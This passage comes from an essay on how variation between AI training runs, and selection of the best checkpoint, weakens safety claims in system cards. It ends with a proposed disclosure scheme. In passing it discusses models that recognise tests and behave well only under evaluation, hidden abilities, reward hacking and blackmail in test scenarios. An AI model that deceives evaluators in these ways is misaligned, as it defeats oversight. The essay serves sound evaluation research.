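Companies also have a more practical reason to care about other runs, because they already make claims about recipes when they argue that a model is safe. One heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is "Experience with prior Anthropic models suggests that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely". A related claim is that the specific training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment. Anthropic also planned to use its findings on Claude Mythos Preview to "inform the release of future Claude models". Evidence from earlier models is much stronger if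 similar recipes reliably produce similar behaviour than if each good result was partly luck. Anthropic therefore has a reason to measure variation between runs, though not necessarily by repeating its largest run.

### Cheaper substitutes

**Repeating only post-training** captures chance in the order of the examples and in reinforcement learning, but leaves out differences between base models. In the jailbreak experiment, the resulting spread would be about half the typical error for a new pretraining run. Leaving out base-model differences may matter less for reward hacking, where much of the chance variation comes from what the model happens to try during reinforcement learning. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the variation in reward hacking comes from the base model.

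Training the larger Olmo 3 base model took over a million GPU-hours, enough for dozens of 7-billion-weight runs like those of Madaan and colleagues, ignoring differences between GPUs. Developers can use small models as proxies to learn whether a recipe's results split into groups and roughly how often bad runs occur. But small models share errors caused by their size, and they may be unable to carry out a complicated deception or find a subtle loophole. Using the small models' spread to estimate the large model's requires a weaker assumption than using their average rate, but that assumption still needs to be checked at several sizes.

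Developers already save several snapshots of each run, so the only extra work is testing them. The results show whether a behaviour is still changing when training ends. If the cheating rate doubled between the last two snapshots, another run that was slightly ahead or behind could easily finish with a very different rate. But all the snapshots share the same initial weights and the same lucky discoveries, so if the model never found a loophole in this run, they can't show what happens in a run where it did. The standard deviation across five snapshots mostly measures how fast the model was changing, so it can't replace the standard deviation across five runs.

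**Perturbing the weights of one trained model.** Weather researchers tested this in 2026, for cases where they have a trained model but can't afford to train it again. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, took four machine-learning weather models that each give a single forecast. To make an ensemble member, they multiplied each chosen weight $w$ by a random factor close to 1:

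$$\tilde w = w\,(1 + \sigma\xi)$$

$\xi$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change, often a few percent. The comparison with purpose-built ensembles covered 112 starting dates and used a skill score based on the CRPS. The skill score is 0 for a forecast of the usual climate and 1 for a perfect forecast. For forecasts ten days ahead, the perturbed models scored 0.04 to 0.13 lower than the best model trained to produce ensembles.

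That is a good result for a method that needs no training, but it took a lot of tuning. Adamov and colleagues found that no part of the network worked best in all four models. With one part, the spread in the map-wide average was about 1.8 times the appropriate size after ten days, because the noise shifted the whole forecast up or down. Using a different part of the same model reduced the spread to about 0.8 times the appropriate size.

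The need for tuning is a serious problem for alignment. Adamov and colleagues could choose $\sigma$ and the location of the noise by comparing forecasts with the weather. An alignment evaluator who doubles $\sigma$ will usually get a wider spread, but has no outcome to compare it with to tell which width is right. The perturbed copies also stay close to one trained model, whereas separate pretraining runs end far apart.

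An evaluator could use real reruns to set $\sigma$. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their post-trained models, so the evaluator could make perturbed copies of one model, measure which jailbreaks work on each, and look for a $\sigma$ that makes the copies differ as much as models trained with different seeds do. If the same $\sigma$ worked across the 25 data recipes and three model sizes, it might be worth trying on a larger model. The weather results suggest it may not carry over to a different architecture.

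### What happens when developers pick the winner

A developer who trains several models will usually want to keep the one that scores best. Whether that model is better than the others depends on how much of its lead is measurement noise.

Jordan tested this by training 60,000 small image classifiers and dividing the test photographs into two halves. The quarter that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best classifier on the first half was no better than average on the second, so choosing a seed by its test score would have hardly helped.

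Le and Cao repeated the exercise for certified robustness, using 50 images in each half. For classifiers of handwritten digits, results on the two halves correlated at about 0.97. For classifiers that detected frost in photographs of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, although the paper gives 0.46 elsewhere. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that gives good results on some images may not do so on others, and they advise against choosing the most robust seed.

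Their own figures suggest an explanation for the contrast. With 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points between equally robust classifiers. On the Mars photographs, the observed standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points for five of the six sizes of change, so there may have been little real difference to confirm on the second half. On the digits, it was at least 20 points, so choosing the best seed was a real improvement there, at least for similar images.

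We can estimate how much of the best-scoring run's lead over the mean is real by multiplying the lead by the score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between runs. Suppose five runs have true cheating rates with a standard deviation of 1 point, and measurement noise has the same standard deviation. The reliability is then 0.5. On average, the run with the lowest measured rate will appear 1.6 points better than the mean but actually be only 0.8 points better. Testing the chosen run again on new prompts corrects the estimate for that checkpoint, but it will still be better, on average, than a typical run of the recipe.

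New prompts of the same kind don't help if the developer has been changing the training to pass the test. Suppose a badly behaved model passes a test 10% of the time, and the developer adjusts the training after every failure without fixing the underlying problem. The chance of a pass within ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. A reader who sees only the final pass would take it for much stronger evidence than it is.

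In 2025, a critic of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 pointed out that the company had evaluated many snapshots and used the results to guide training, apparently until enough of the tests passed. Any model released this way will pass the tests, whether or not it is well aligned. It might have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests, or it might be the first lucky result from a training recipe whose other models often fail. A deceptive model that recognized the tests would also pass.

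Some of the card's authors replied that this misdescribed their process. They said they had mostly searched for new ways to make the model misbehave, so it had no fixed set of questions to memorize. For some problems, such as a tendency to blackmail people in test scenarios, they had not attempted a targeted fix, because training on similar scenarios would have been too narrow. They had also tested early snapshots and similar older models, and thought that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point. They had never meant the assessment to prove that the model was safe.

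The reply answers the charge of memorizing a fixed test, but the authors conceded that the same problem returns if developers keep training until their best search finds nothing. They also hadn't kept any evaluation entirely unused until the end, although they gave more weight to those that had influenced training less. The argument about early snapshots is reasonable for a model that becomes deceptive gradually, but weaker for one that learns to recognize tests before it learns to misbehave.

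The critic suggested letting some evaluations influence training only rarely, and ideally running them only once, after all other work is finished. This is much cheaper than training another model. It makes the result for the released checkpoint more trustworthy, but doesn't show how other runs would have turned out.

### What developers report now

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) writes that it "tested multiple different model snapshots" to see how dangerous capabilities developed during training. These included ordinary versions and "helpful-only" versions without the safety training. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a description of a check for whether the model was hiding its abilities, which used transcripts from "two partially-trained snapshots from the Claude Opus 4.6 training run", among others. The snapshots and helpful-only versions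 differ in the amount and kind of training, but none of them repeats the same training with a new seed.

A system card that covers two named models doesn't necessarily cover two training runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "two configurations of our latest and most capable large language model".

More recent cards compare a new model with the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's results on election integrity were "slightly lower than Claude Opus 5 but within the margin of error". If that margin covers only uncertainty in the test, even a difference outside it could come from a lucky or unlucky training run. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 presents alignment risk as a change from earlier assessments, or "as a Delta", as Mowshowitz (2026) puts it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. This avoids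 repetition, but the older evidence applies only to the extent that the new model resembles the earlier ones.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks and notes that "evals are subject to some variation". To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the jailbreak prompts from an attacking model not used in training. After publication, it also clarified which alignment evaluations it had built only after training, and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". These steps address the problem of training against the test well, but the card's sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks don't mention a second training run.

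OpenAI also makes a claim about its training method when it reports high refusal rates, "which we believe reflects the effectiveness of our robustness training". The evidence is a comparison between models that differ in many other ways. Some of the differences in results are so large that the seed is an unlikely explanation. For example, the success rate of attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other content fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold drop. Luck in training would be a serious alternative explanation for a change of a point or two.

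Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 also addresses selection directly, in a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". (Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it.) So both companies recognize that passing a test is weaker evidence if the test shaped the model. They seem to publish much less about variation between full training runs, though they may study it internally on smaller models.

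Advice for researchers has a similar gap. Beyer and colleagues' guidelines for more reliable safety evaluations cover the choice of prompts, automated attacks, the sampling of responses and AI judges, which are all sources of noise in testing an existing model. The same paper gives an opposing view, that current limitations often have practical reasons, and that argument is even stronger for retraining.

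### A graded reporting scheme

No single rule suits both a study of small models and the release of a frontier model. The scheme below synthesizes the arguments and evidence above and is not an existing standard. It sets a higher number of runs when the claim is about a training recipe and when runs are cheap.

| | Training | Results to report | Forecasting tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method paper** | Five runs of each method, or at least three, from matched base models where possible | Every run's score, and the average difference with an interval over runs | A range for the next run |
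| **Small-model study of variation** | Ten or more runs of each recipe | The share of bad runs, the worst run after retesting, and how much variation comes from each stage | Spread-error ratio, rank histogram and fair CRPS, if larger models serve as outcomes |
| **Frontier release** | One full run, with repeated post-training or small-model runs where affordable | Direct tests of the released checkpoint, some of them unused in training, plus results from snapshots | Forecasts of behaviour with real users, checked after release |

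For a method paper, five runs are much better than three, because the 95% interval for a mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Researchers who apply a method to many base models and datasets could reasonably use one run for most of them and do repeat runs for only a few. They don't need the spread-error ratio or a rank histogram, which are uninformative for interchangeable runs.

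The tools of ensemble forecasting become useful when someone uses small models to predict large ones for many recipes. With fewer than about 25 recipes, it's better to list each forecast beside its outcome than to calculate a ratio.

For a frontier release, the most important thing is to match each error bar to a claim. Where only one full run exists, the developer should disclose:

- that the recipe was run once, and which sources of variation the intervals cover;
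- how many checkpoints and variants were candidates for release, and which scores decided between them;
- which evaluations influenced training, how often the team looked at their results, and which ones it kept back until the end;
- which runs the team stopped, restarted or abandoned because of bad behaviour;
- which safety claims rely on earlier models or smaller runs, and how similar their recipes were.

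Reports can easily omit the number of abandoned runs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked". A recipe that produced a good model in its only attempt differs from one that produced one good model in eight attempts, even if the two released models score the same.

None of this requires another training run, and much of it would fit in a few sentences. A developer might write: "The model answered 2.0% of harmful requests (95% interval 1.7% to 2.3%, accounting for the choice of prompts and sampled responses). We completed one full training run, so we do not know how much this rate would change with another seed. We compared 14 checkpoints and chose this one for its coding score. Six of our eight alignment evaluations influenced training, and we ran the other two once, on the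 final checkpoint."
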